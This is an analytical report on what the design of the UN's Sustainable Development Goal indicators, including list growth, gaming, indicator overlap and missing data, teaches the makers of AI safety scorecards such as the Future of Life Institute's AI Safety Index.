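# Building and judging AI safety scorecards: lessons from the Sustainable Development Goal indicators

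## What the Sustainable Development Goal indicators and AI safety scorecards are

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims, such as ending poverty and protecting the oceans, that all 193 United Nations member states adopted in 2015 and pledged to reach by 2030. Governments and UN agencies track progress with 234 indicators. An indicator is a defined, repeatable measurement that stands in for something people want to know. Nobody can observe a population's health directly, so statisticians count things related to it, such as how many mothers survive childbirth.

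AI safety scorecards are newer and there are far fewer of them. Over the past three years or so, non-profits, academics and testing firms have started to publish grades for AI companies and their models. A scorecard here is a published assessment that scores or grades companies, models or countries on a set of indicators, with or without an overall rank. Its makers face problems that SDG statisticians have dealt with for a decade, including missing data and subjects with a strong interest in looking good.

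### Goals, targets and indicators

The SDGs are organised into goals, targets and indicators. Goal 3, for example, is to "ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages". That is too broad to measure, so governments agreed on more specific targets under each goal, 169 in total. Target 3.1 is to bring the global maternal mortality ratio below 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. Indicator 3.1.1, which sits under that target, is the ratio itself, the number of women who die of causes linked to pregnancy or childbirth for every 100,000 babies born alive. The World Health Organization keeps the indicator's metadata sheet, which defines the indicator and lists who is responsible for it (WHO, 2025).

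A target can have more than one indicator. Target 3.1 also has indicator 3.1.2, which Malta's National Statistics Office (2026) lists as the proportion of births attended by skilled health personnel. The first indicator measures an outcome, maternal deaths, while the second measures a means of reducing them. A country could have a midwife at every birth and still lose mothers because it lacks blood for transfusions or passable roads to hospitals. The distinction also matters for AI, where outcomes are much harder to count than precautions.

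Progress on 3.1 has been poor. Xinhua's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026) put maternal mortality at nearly three times the global target, which works out at roughly 200 deaths per 100,000 births. The shortfall is clear because the target states a quantity to reach. Only about 30 per cent of the targets do, according to research cited in *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), the UN expert group on SDG indicators' review of its own work. Target 16.6, for instance, sets no such quantity. It calls for effective, accountable and transparent institutions at all levels without saying how effective they must be.

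The official list of Sustainable Development Goal indicators has 251 entries but only 234 different indicators. Thirteen indicators are listed under two or three targets each, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* page.

### Who does what in the official system

The UN Statistical Commission is the highest body in international statistics and makes the final technical decisions on the SDG indicators. In March 2015 it set up the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) to choose them. The group's members are national statistical offices, the government bodies that run censuses and household surveys and compile official figures, while international agencies attend as observers. International agencies had led the equivalent group for the Millennium Development Goals, the SDGs' predecessors, and IAEG-SDGs acknowledges that the change caused friction while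 everyone worked out their new roles. The Commission agreed on the list of indicators in March 2017, and the UN General Assembly adopted it that July.

Every indicator also has a custodian agency, the international body responsible for its method and global data. WHO is the custodian for maternal mortality, and it shares the indicator on skilled attendance with the UN children's fund, UNICEF. The custodian develops the method, collects figures from countries and makes them comparable, since countries record deaths in different ways and some barely record them at all. It checks its estimates with the countries concerned, then calculates regional and global totals. The UN Statistics Division, which acts as secretariat to the expert group, gathers the results and coordinates the yearly report on global progress. According to IAEG-SDGs, the global database grew from 330,000 data points in 2016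 to more than 3 million by 2025.

Some indicators were not ready for use when the UN adopted them, so the expert group sorts indicators into tiers. Tier I and Tier II indicators have an agreed method, but data are widely available for Tier I and patchy for Tier II. Tier III was for indicators with no agreed method, and it has been empty since 2020.

In addition to the custodians' data, governments submit their own reports to the UN on their progress towards the SDGs, called Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs). VNRs are optional, but almost all governments have written one, with 190 countries taking part according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. A government chooses the subjects and evidence in its VNR, whereas a custodian such as WHO applies one method to maternal deaths in every country.

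### Official reporting and the SDG Index

The UN's annual report on the goals covers the world and its regions, and the official system does not rank countries. According to Xinhua, the July 2026 report found that 36 per cent of the targets that statisticians can assess are on track, nearly half are stalling, and 15 per cent have gone backwards.

That answer comes from the SDG Index, which people often mistake for a UN product. Its publisher is the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), an organisation of research institutions that works under the auspices of the UN Secretary-General. Independent experts write the report, according to *Despite Geopolitical Headwinds and Slow Progress, Global Commitment to the SDGs Holds* (2026), SDSN's press release for the eleventh edition. SDSN's *Preliminary SDG Index and SDG Dashboard* (2016), the draft that preceded the first edition, described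 the index and dashboard as unofficial measures that do not replace official statistics.

The SDG Index is a composite index, a single number that combines several indicators. Each country gets a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best achievable performance on all 17 goals. In its 2026 edition, *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) ranks 169 countries, from Finland at 87.4 to South Sudan at 39.9. The remaining UN members have country profiles but no rank, because too much of their data is missing.

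The index also uses different evidence from the official system. SDSN's *Methodology* (2026) lists 101 indicators for all countries and 22 more for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. About two thirds of the data come from international organisations such as WHO and the World Bank, and the rest from less traditional sources, including the Gallup World Poll, Oxfam and Reporters Without Borders. To keep countries comparable, SDSN accepts no estimates directly from national statistical offices, even though those offices are central to the official process and sometimes have newer figures.

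Such choices affect the results. The UN found 36 per cent of assessable targets on track in 2026, while Fuller and colleagues found 16.5 per cent. Neither figure need be wrong, because the two teams use different indicators, and the network counts an indicator as on track for the world only if it has improved consistently both since 2015 and in the most recent year. IAEG-SDGs attributes such discrepancies to the lack of a common method for measuring progress, particularly on targets without a number or a clear direction. If results can differ this much after ten years of work by the world's statisticians, readers should expect AI scorecards to differ too.

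A rating measures each subject against a set of criteria, so every subject can do well at once. By contrast, the International Institute for Sustainable Development explains in *Magic Numbers* that one party can rise in a ranking only if another falls. A country may improve its health, schools and air and still drop in the ranking because other countries improved faster.

### The AI scorecards

AI scorecards can be practice-based or test-based. A practice-based scorecard scores what a company says and does about safety, such as its policies, disclosures and governance, which compilers assess by reading documents and asking questions. A test-based scorecard scores how a model behaves on safety tests, in which compilers send it thousands of prompts and tally its responses.

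The best-known practice-based scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using published material and a questionnaire to the companies. The indicators fall into six domains, including risk assessment and "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a serious plan for keeping very powerful systems under control. Much of the evidence comes from each company's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored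 above a C- on existential safety.

Three other projects belong to the practice-based group. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how companies manage risk. AI Lab Watch, a website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scored leading developers on what they were doing to avoid catastrophe. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere began in 2023, measures only how much developers disclose about their models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators, so a company could score well by openly reporting poor practices.

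The newest test-based scorecard is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines five evaluations into one score for each model. Four are adapted from public tests, and the firm built the fifth to check whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks. The firm counts how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. For now the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

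In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, scores the safeguards around a model by how much money someone would need to get past them reliably. Its researchers estimate the amount by attacking the safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking and defending AI systems, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Gray Swan also publishes a separate report on each model with the result of each test.

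Governments are also scored on AI. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) had researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions look for laws, policies and evidence that anyone was carrying them out. The average score was about 35 out of 100. Government policy counts for 60 per cent of the score, the work of civil society groups for 10 per cent, and background conditions such as the rule of law for 30 per cent. The index does not cover individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies.

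| Scorecard | Maker | Type | Subject | Indicators | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Practice-based | Nine AI companies | 37 | July 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | Test-based | AI models: refusal of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones | 5 evaluations | December 2026 |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | Test-based | Safeguards of four AI models | 1 measure: estimated cost of getting past them | July 2026 |
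| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan | Test-based | AI models: misuse, safeguards, behaviour of agents | 17 benchmarks | Continuous; update of 2 December 2026 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Adams and colleagues | Country-level | AI governance in 135 countries | 38 | 2026 (second edition) |

None of these measures counts harm, and AI has no equivalent of the maternal mortality ratio. A published safety framework, like skilled care at birth (indicator 3.1.2), is a reason to expect fewer disasters. Safety tests come closer to measuring outcomes because they record what a model actually does, but only under laboratory conditions.

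### Goodhart's law and gaming

People who publish scores hope that others will act on them, but a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is the usual, broader form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them to guide policy.

Suppose the manager of a telephone helpline wants callers to get help quickly, notices that the best staff have short calls, and starts paying a bonus for short calls. Within a month the average call is two minutes shorter. Some staff have learned to solve problems faster, but others cut off difficult callers or pass them to a colleague, and those callers ring back the next day. Short calls were a fair sign of good service before the bonus, but now the manager can't tell whether a short call means the caller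 was helped.

The staff who cut callers off are gaming the measure. Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. The staff who got better at the job raised the same number, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the work has improved. Gaming doesn't require bad faith. A new employee who has heard only that calls must be short may think that she is doing what the manager wants.

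The AI scorecards invite the same thing, if only because companies read them. The Future of Life Institute publishes a list of recommendations for each company, under a heading about how to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". It advises several companies to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. This would be a real gain if the policy protected employees who speak up, but a policy that exists only on paper would mainly raise the company's score. The institute rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, for example, but adds that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

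### Scoring states and scoring companies

Lessons from the SDGs apply only partly to AI, because states and companies have different relationships with the people who score them. States helped shape the SDG indicators at nearly every stage. Their diplomats negotiated the goals and targets, and statisticians had to work with those targets whether or not they were measurable. National statistical offices sit on the expert group and supply much of the data, and custodian agencies check estimates with them before publication. A government that helped choose an indicator has a harder time dismissing a bad result, but it also had the chance to argue for an indicator that would suit it.

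AI companies are mostly graded by outsiders. The Future of Life Institute decides what goes into its index and recruits the reviewers, while the companies contribute published material and answers to a questionnaire. No agreement binds a company to accept its grade. No custodian agency sets methods for the whole field either, so "safety" may mean quite different things in two scorecards. However, Artificial Analysis worked out the list of risks behind its index with partners that include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which release their own models. Outsiders also score states, in the SDG Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, though Fuller and colleagues held a public consultation before the 2026 edition that drew comments from about 20 national governments and federal agencies.

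The two also differ in how many subjects they cover. The UN has 193 member states, while the best-known AI scorecard covers about nine companies. With 169 countries in a ranking, statisticians can use the spread of results to design the scale. SDSN sets the bottom of each indicator's scale at the 2.5th percentile, so that a few extreme cases do not distort the rest. Nine companies are too few for a meaningful 2.5th percentile, and one company's bad half-year can reorder the table. This happened between December 2025 and July 2026, when xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta climbed from sixth to fourth. The advantage of a small field is that seven experts can read and debate the evidence on all nine companies, which no panel could do for every country.

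The SDG indicators change more slowly than AI safety scorecards. They get small refinements each year and had full reviews in 2020 and 2025. What they measure usually changes slowly too, so a health minister can still plan from a maternal mortality figure that is two years old. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index in 20 months, growing from six companies to nine, and its July 2026 edition already left out anything that happened after 3 June. AI models change even faster. Gray Swan dated five new model reports between 10 and 18 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard when it opened at the end of July, and by mid-November Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Sol.

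## Deciding what to measure and how many indicators to use

The Millennium Development Goals, which ran from 2000 to 2015, ended with 60 indicators for eight goals. The SDGs have 234 indicators for 17 goals. The UN Statistical Commission had asked in 2015 for a framework of limited size, and IAEG-SDGs began by looking for one indicator per target. Both aims had failed within a year, under pressures that the makers of AI scorecards now face too.

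### How the SDG list grew

Diplomats agreed on the 169 targets before anyone had established whether statisticians could measure them. Statisticians sent the negotiators 29 technical notes on what existing data could support, matched possible indicators to the draft targets, and asked for numbers and deadlines wherever possible. But the negotiators did not have to follow this advice, and most of the final targets set no number to reach. By the last round of talks in 2015, governments had agreed not to reopen the substance of the targets because each was part of a political bargain, so even targets that could not be measured stayed as they were.

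Governments also required the indicators to cover every target, give all targets equal weight and avoid "new or contentious issues", according to Koerber's *Eyes on the data* (2024), which blames part of the SDGs' poor progress on the design of their indicators. These requirements ruled out any selection, so a statistician who thought that 40 targets mattered most still had to find an indicator for the other 129.

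In December 2014 the diplomats leading the talks asked for a preliminary list of indicators by the following March. International agencies suggested indicators from their own fields, and statistical offices in 70 countries quickly checked whether they could produce the figures. This produced 304 provisional indicators. The new expert group first met in June 2015 and had to deliver a complete framework by March 2016. In that time it held three public consultations and received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations.

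Koerber cites earlier research estimating that influential indicators take five to ten years to develop, because the people who will use them have to come to trust them. The SDG process did not allow that much time. The group's first meeting, which both diplomats and statisticians attended in New York, ended in what one account called a "shouting match", and the group has not met in that city since.

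The framework that governments adopted had 230 indicators, and 83 of them had no agreed method.

### Why it grew, and why it has not shrunk

Many targets have several parts that no single number could cover. Target 8.9, for instance, calls for sustainable tourism policies that also provide jobs and support local culture and goods. According to Koerber, politicians wanted one indicator per target because a single figure is easier to use in public debate, while statisticians warned that proper measurement would take at least 500. The adopted list falls between the two. It is too long for many statistical offices to fill in, yet many targets still have an indicator that measures only a small part of them. For example, Target 5.b is about using technology to empower women, and its only indicator is the proportion of people who own a mobile phone, by sex.

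An extra indicator also puts little burden on the agency that proposes it. An agency that gets an indicator for its subject gains a place in the yearly progress report, while national statistical offices do most of the data collection. IAEG-SDGs recalls that its members came under heavy pressure in the early days to approve or remove particular indicators. Some custodian agencies sought support from national ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted.

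Political pressure lengthened the list but also weakened it, because governments opposed indicators on sensitive subjects. Some instructed their own statisticians in the group to oppose certain indicators. Koerber's example is the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest tenth of a population by that of the poorest 40 per cent. It was in the draft of March 2015 but disappeared during the final negotiations. A measure based on the better-known Gini coefficient was added later, but the Gini coefficient is less sensitive to changes at the very top and bottom.

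Once an indicator is on the list, it tends to stay there. The General Assembly provided for two comprehensive reviews, in 2020 and 2025. The 2020 review reduced the total from 232 to 231. The expert group tried to be strict for 2025, and its *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators*, from 2024, gives the rules. The total was to stay the same. The group would consider additions only in exceptional cases, and a new indicator needed an agreed method and data for at least 40 per cent of countries. The group could delete an indicator that had produced no data or that countries found too hard.

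The group received 68 proposals, of which 42 would revise an indicator, 23 would add one and three would replace one. None would delete one. After a public consultation with more than 700 responses, the group recommended 11 changes, including three additions, and the number of indicators rose from 231 to 234 despite the rule.

During the same review, the group looked at the indicators for which it had little or no data. It accepted that countries had found many of them exceptionally hard to compile, but recommended keeping them all until 2030. This is understandable for any single indicator, because a country may have spent years building a survey for it, and dropping the indicator would waste that work and break the series. But applying the same reasoning to every indicator means that none is ever dropped.

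When the group did delete an indicator, the result was not encouraging. Target 8.9 once had an indicator for the share of tourism jobs that were in sustainable tourism. The 2020 review removed it for lack of data and left only tourism's contribution to GDP, which a country can raise without making tourism more sustainable. Small island states, whose economies depend on tourism, protested. In 2022 the group set up a task team of 13 countries and five international or regional organisations, and the 2025 review added a replacement, the number of people employed in tourism. The target now has two indicators again, but neither measures sustainability.

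The headline total also understates the growth. Indicator 4.7.1 measures how far global citizenship education and education for sustainable development each feature in national policies, curricula, teacher training and student assessment. One indicator therefore requires eight assessments, and the 2025 review added a "greening" component. IAEG-SDGs discouraged proposals of this kind during the review because they add to the reporting burden. A revision can also change what an indicator measures without changing the total. Indicator 17.17.1 originally covered money committed to public-private and civil society partnerships, but since 2020 it has covered only public-private partnerships for infrastructure.

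### What a long list costs and what it buys

In 2015 a group of development organisations estimated the cost at $1 billion a year. In 2016 the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data estimated $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year for 144 low- and middle-income countries, counting only the indicators that already had an agreed method. Koerber cites about $650 million a year from the same partnership, so the estimates presumably count different things. IAEG-SDGs says such figures did not necessarily influence which indicators it chose. Most of the extra funding that countries and agencies had expected never arrived.

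In its 2026 review of the decade, IAEG-SDGs calls the framework "overly complex for many countries to implement". This criticism carries some weight because many of the 26 experts who worked on the review had helped to build the framework. Their judgment that it was on balance a major achievement needs more caution for the same reason. They recommend that any goals after 2030 avoid excessive numbers of targets and indicators, and that a small core set be considered for comparing countries. Regions and countries could add indicators for their own priorities, and specialists could run separate, linked frameworks for their subjects. The 2022 global biodiversity agreement already layers its indicators in this way, with headline indicators at the top and component indicators below. However, the experts don't suggest a size for the core set or name any indicators to drop, and governments and agencies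 would fight over those decisions.

There are good reasons to use many indicators. Critics accused the Millennium Development Goals of cherry-picking, because governments could make progress by helping the people who were easiest to reach. The SDGs promised to "leave no one behind", which led to a long list of indicators with breakdowns by sex, age, disability and other characteristics. According to IAEG-SDGs, the SDGs gave statisticians political cover to measure corruption, bribery and illicit financial flows, which many governments had not measured. Civil society groups helped to get deaths in armed conflict onto the list. Detailed breakdowns have exposed inequalities among women and girls who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

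A short list would probably have missed much of this. The 2025 entry rules would have excluded all 83 indicators that began without an agreed method, yet by 2020 agencies and governments had found methods for those still on the list. If a core set included only what countries already measure well, neglected subjects would stay neglected. IAEG-SDGs also warns that selective coverage can help governments avoid politically sensitive areas.

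But a long list of indicators can still miss important topics. Target 10.2 is to promote inclusion regardless of age, sex, disability, race, ethnicity, origin, religion or economic status, while its indicator covers only sex, age and disability. Koerber found no indicator in the framework that explicitly mentions race. Until the 2020 review, the framework had more than 230 indicators but none for a country's total greenhouse gas emissions.

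### How AI scorecards have grown

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute is growing in the same way, on a much smaller scale. It had 33 indicators in July 2025 and 37 a year later.

| Edition | Indicators | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 33 | | |
| December 2025 | 35 | Two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, by a UK government institute and by Cisco | A set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety; whether the company signed the EU's code of practice, the 2024 Seoul commitments and the institute's own statement on superintelligence |
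| July 2026 | 37 | None | Major safety incidents and the company's response; military use of AI |

The two removals made sense because nobody could repeat those tests on newly released models, and the results would soon have described models that companies had replaced. The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks measure similar things, and the center could run them on the latest models.

The additions of December 2025 are harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute wanted to track whether companies join the main voluntary commitments on AI risk, which is reasonable, but signatures take little effort to collect or to give. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing now record whether a company has signed, filed or answered something, including the institute's own questionnaire. One of them covers the superintelligence statement, which the institute issued in October 2025 and which supports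 a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company could publish everything it knows about its models and still decline to endorse that. The indicator measures agreement with a policy position, so if it belongs anywhere, it belongs under existential safety. Including it also resembles an agency getting an entry for its own subject in the SDG indicators.

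The two indicators added in July 2026 fill a gap. Until then, the "current harms" domain consisted mainly of benchmark results and safeguards, with no record of actual incidents. The new incident record comes closer to measuring outcomes than almost any other indicator in the index, although it covers only incidents that became public. The military indicator has the same fault as an SDG target with many parts. It covers both how much a company supplies to armed forces and what safeguards govern that work, so a poor assessment could mean a large defence business or a small one with weak rules. The institute removed no indicators to add these two. It keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company from one edition to the next, much as the UN protects its existing series.

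The number of indicators in a scorecard depends partly on how it groups what it measures. SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's structure for the safety frameworks domain of its own scorecard, but condensed it into four indicators, on identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk.

The Global Index on Responsible AI took the opposite approach and was fully redesigned for its second edition (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). The first edition scored 19 themes in three ways each, giving 57 combinations, while the second has 38 indicators. The section on non-state groups now covers only civil society organisations, partly to reduce the work for researchers in each country. Even so, the team assessed 68,138 data points, or roughly 500 per country. Readers can no longer compare a country's overall score with its score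 in the first edition, and the team compares only 14 of the 38 indicators with counterparts in that edition.

### How much another indicator adds

Indicators overlap. A company that publishes a detailed safety framework probably also has a whistleblower policy and commissions outside tests, so knowing about the first helps predict the other two. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 when two indicators are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

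A short calculation shows what the overlap does to a long list. Suppose that a scorecard averages *n* indicators, that each has the same variance *v* (a measure of how widely its scores scatter), and that every pair has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If the indicators were independent of one another, the average of *m* of them would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent indicators that the list is worth:

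*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 10/5.5, or about 1.8, with ten indicators and 37/19, or about 1.9, with 37. The additional 27 indicators together add roughly an eighth of one independent indicator. As the list grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation no list is equivalent to more than two independent indicators.

| Average correlation | 5 indicators | 10 indicators | 37 indicators | Upper limit |
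|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 37 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody can check it directly for the AI Safety Index because its reviewers grade whole domains, not single indicators. The domain grades offer a hint. The average correlation between pairs of domains across the nine companies is about 0.85, based on the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, converted to grade points. By the formula, six domains with that much overlap count for little more than one. Current harms, the domain that relies most on tests of models, overlaps less with the others. Its average correlation with the other five is about 0.7, while those five average about 0.9 with one another.

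These figures are rough because there are only nine companies, the published grades are rounded, and the same expert may grade several domains and carry an impression of a company from one to the next. Grades for whole domains also tend to agree more closely than single indicators would. Still, the figures suggest that a seventh domain based on company documents would do little to distinguish the companies, and that better tests of models would do more.

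If indicators are highly correlated because they all reflect safety, a few of them are enough. When the correlation between indicators is 0.5, the average of ten has a correlation of about 0.95 with the quality they share, and using 37 raises this only to 0.99. But the shared quality may be something else, such as a habit of publishing documents. Adding more indicators of the same kind would then measure that habit very precisely, and the scorecard would look more reliable without measuring safety any better.

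An indicator is not worth including just because it correlates weakly with the others. The statistical audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI recalculated the ranking with one indicator left out at a time. Dropping the low-carbon share of a country's energy changed the ranking most, and this indicator also had the weakest correlation that the audit flagged, 0.14 with the rule of law. It adds new information to the index, but about energy rather than responsible AI. Dropping it still shifted countries by only 34 places in total, or about a quarter of a place for each of the 135 countries. The indicator for fairness and non-discrimination, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.93 with its group's overall score. Adeleke and colleagues call it "somewhat redundant" and considered giving it less weight, but kept the weights equal for simplicity and ease of communication.

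The formula also applies only when the goal is to tell subjects apart. Six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety, so that domain doesn't help rank those six, but their grades may still be the most important finding in the index. An indicator that nearly always agrees with the others can also be useful when it doesn't, such as when a company with excellent policies has a run of serious incidents.

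### A procedure for choosing indicators

Building a scorecard should start with a sentence that states what it measures, precisely enough that a stranger could use it to reject an indicator. "AI safety" is too broad because almost anything fits it. A more useful sentence is "How likely this company is to detect a dangerous model and stop its release". It clearly covers outside testing before release and protection for employees who raise the alarm, but not signing a statement about superintelligence. It also excludes user privacy, though that may deserve its own scorecard. Without such a sentence, a subject can get full marks without doing what the heading describes, as a country can with the tourism target.

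Before collecting any data, the makers should then write down what each indicator would change, which might be a company's grade, a recommendation, or a decision by a particular reader such as an insurer or a regulator. For military use of AI, they would have to decide whether a large defence contract with strong safeguards should lower a grade, and would quickly see that the indicator combines how much military work a company does with how well it safeguards that work. If neither a good result nor a bad one would change anything, they can drop the indicator. Where earlier scores exist, they can easily test an indicator's effect by recalculating the ranking without it. Some indicators will barely move the ranking but still be worth publishing, perhaps because they reveal a failing that every company shares. These can go in an unscored annex, which keeps some of the breadth that a strict core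 set would lose.

The makers should also cap the number of scored indicators before anyone sends in proposals. The table above suggests that going beyond about ten adds little if the indicators overlap heavily, and rather more if the makers have deliberately chosen different kinds of evidence. At a correlation of 0.2, going from ten to 37 adds the equivalent of almost one independent indicator and takes nearly four times the work. The cap should cover the items researchers have to fill in as well as the headings, or single indicators will expand to hold many items, as indicator 4.7.1 did. Adding an indicator can also change the weight of the existing ones, which is a reason to settle the number before the weights.

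A cap on the number of indicators won't hold on its own, as the 2025 review showed. It also needed a rule that anyone proposing a new indicator must name the one it will replace. Under that rule, the Future of Life Institute could have made room for safety incidents and military use by merging the three signature indicators from December 2025 into one. Publishing one edition with grades under both the old and new lists would let readers see which grade changes come from the companies and which from the new list.

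Under this rule, a government or company that dislikes an indicator could use a rival proposal to get it removed, and the case of the Palma ratio shows how quietly that can happen. The scorecard's makers, not the governments or companies being scored, should therefore decide which indicators to remove and publish their reasons each time.

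## Scoring when data are missing

The makers of a scorecard need a value for every subject on each indicator, but they rarely have them all. When a value is missing, they can score the subject on its remaining indicators, count the missing value as a failure, estimate it, or leave the subject out. This choice can determine which of two companies scores higher.

### How the UN sorts indicators by their data

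The expert group on SDG indicators introduced its tiers in 2016. IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) requires a Tier I indicator to have an agreed method and regular data from at least half of the countries, and from countries with at least half of the population, in every region where it is relevant. Suppose six of a region's ten countries publish figures on child marriage, but those six hold only 40 per cent of the region's people. The indicator stays in Tier II, however good the data are elsewhere.

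| | At adoption | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I | 83 | 165 |
| Tier II | 59 | 61 |
| Tier III | 83 | 0 |
| Several tiers | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 230 | 234 |

Indicators with several tiers have parts that fall into different classes. The counts had not changed by the end of March 2026.

The table shows real progress, but Tier I is a modest standard. An indicator can reach it with almost half the countries in every region producing no data for it, and the definition sets no minimum frequency for "regularly". The group designed the tiers to help plan data collection and warns that a country's own data may not match the global tier.

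### Why coverage figures disagree

In its 2026 review of the decade, IAEG-SDGs gives several figures for how much SDG data exists, and they vary widely because each measures something different.

| What counts as covered | Result |
|---|---|
| The indicator has data in the global database | 232 indicators in 2025 |
| The indicator has good coverage | Almost 70 per cent of indicators |
| The indicator has sufficient data at country level | About 55 per cent of indicators |
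| Goal 5: at least one value from any year up to 2025 | 57.4 per cent |
| Goals 5, 11, 13 and 16: at least two values since 2015 | Below 30 per cent for each Goal |

The last row matters most for judging progress, because a trend needs at least two values. Its four Goals cover gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace, justice and strong institutions. Rich countries also have gaps in their data. The OECD finds that its members have data for 75 to 85 per cent of the targets, but on average they can measure their distance from only 114 of the 169.

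Road deaths, indicator 3.6.1, show how much measured coverage can depend on the definition used. The indicator is in Tier I, but Adib, Salama and colleagues (2026), in *Data gaps affecting health-related sustainable development goal indicators*, looked for a value for every country in every year from 2015 to 2024 and reported that 97 per cent were missing. The database held 386 values, all for the same year, in two series, or about one per series for each of the 194 countries in the study. Coverage is therefore almost complete if one value per country is enough, but there is none if a trend is needed. The 97 per cent may also be too high. Two series for 194 countries over ten years make 3,880 values, a third of the number the study expected, so by that count about 90 per cent are missing.

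The study covered 43 health-related indicators under 27 targets. Eight of the targets lacked more than 90 per cent of their values, and four of those eight have only Tier I indicators. Some of the gaps are harmless because agencies don't report every indicator yearly and figures can take up to two years to process. In 2024, the latest year, 41 of the 43 indicators lacked more than 90 per cent of their values, compared with 11 in 2019.

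Scorecard makers can apply a coverage test to their own indicators too. SDSN, which publishes the SDG Index, generally uses an indicator only if data exist for at least 80 per cent of UN member states with more than a million people. For a scorecard of nine AI companies, that standard would require data from eight, and the Tier I rule of one half would require data from five.

### Modelled values and the right to check them

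When a country has no figure, the custodian agency often estimates one with a statistical model. The model may use the country's earlier figures, trends over time, data from neighbouring countries, and social or economic conditions correlated with the indicator. Of the 43 health indicators, 21 use only estimates, 15 use only collected data, and seven use both.

Modelled estimates can make something look well measured when it is hard to measure. Counting maternal deaths is harder than finding out whether a midwife attended a birth, yet Adib and colleagues found 11 per cent of values missing for maternal mortality and 62 per cent for skilled attendance. WHO estimates maternal mortality, while surveys supply much of the data for skilled attendance. A modelled figure is often the best available, but it is least informative about a country that has departed from the usual pattern. If a government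 cut maternal deaths much faster than its neighbours and nobody collected the data, a model that relies on those neighbours would probably miss the improvement.

National statistical offices have objected to this practice for years. Many say they cannot see how agencies alter their data before release, and that the international figure then contradicts the one they published at home. Some regard this as a matter of sovereignty. In the early years of the SDGs, disagreements sometimes stopped publication. Adib and colleagues add that global estimates can make a country feel less ownership of its figures, and can discourage spending on collecting real data by giving the impression that enough already exists.

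The UN's rule is that agencies should produce estimates "in full consultation with national statistical authorities" (United Nations, *Note to the reader*, 2026). Countries should be able to review what agencies publish about them, especially modelled or adjusted figures, and the Statistical Commission endorsed criteria for this review in 2019. In practice the reviews are uneven. Requests can be unclear or go to an out-of-date mailing list, and the national statistical office may have nobody who knows the subject.

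An AI scorecard that estimates something about a company should give the company the same opportunity to respond, with a deadline so that the company can't delay a bad grade by not replying.

### Why gaps are rarely random

Values are usually missing for reasons related to what they would have been, so leaving them out can bias the average. If the gaps were random, leaving them out would make the average less precise but would not bias it.

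Many gaps in SDG data come from a lack of money and staff. Household surveys supply data for about a third of SDG indicators, according to the United Nations' *Unlocking the power of data for sustainable development*, and they are expensive. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Data gaps towards health development goals, 47 low- and middle-income countries*, checked which of the 47 least developed countries had used 14 international surveys to collect health data. Nine had collected no data on any of the indicators between 2015 and 2020, and 20 had collected none between 2018 and 2020. Cuts in foreign funding now threaten the Demographic and Health Surveys, on which many countries rely.

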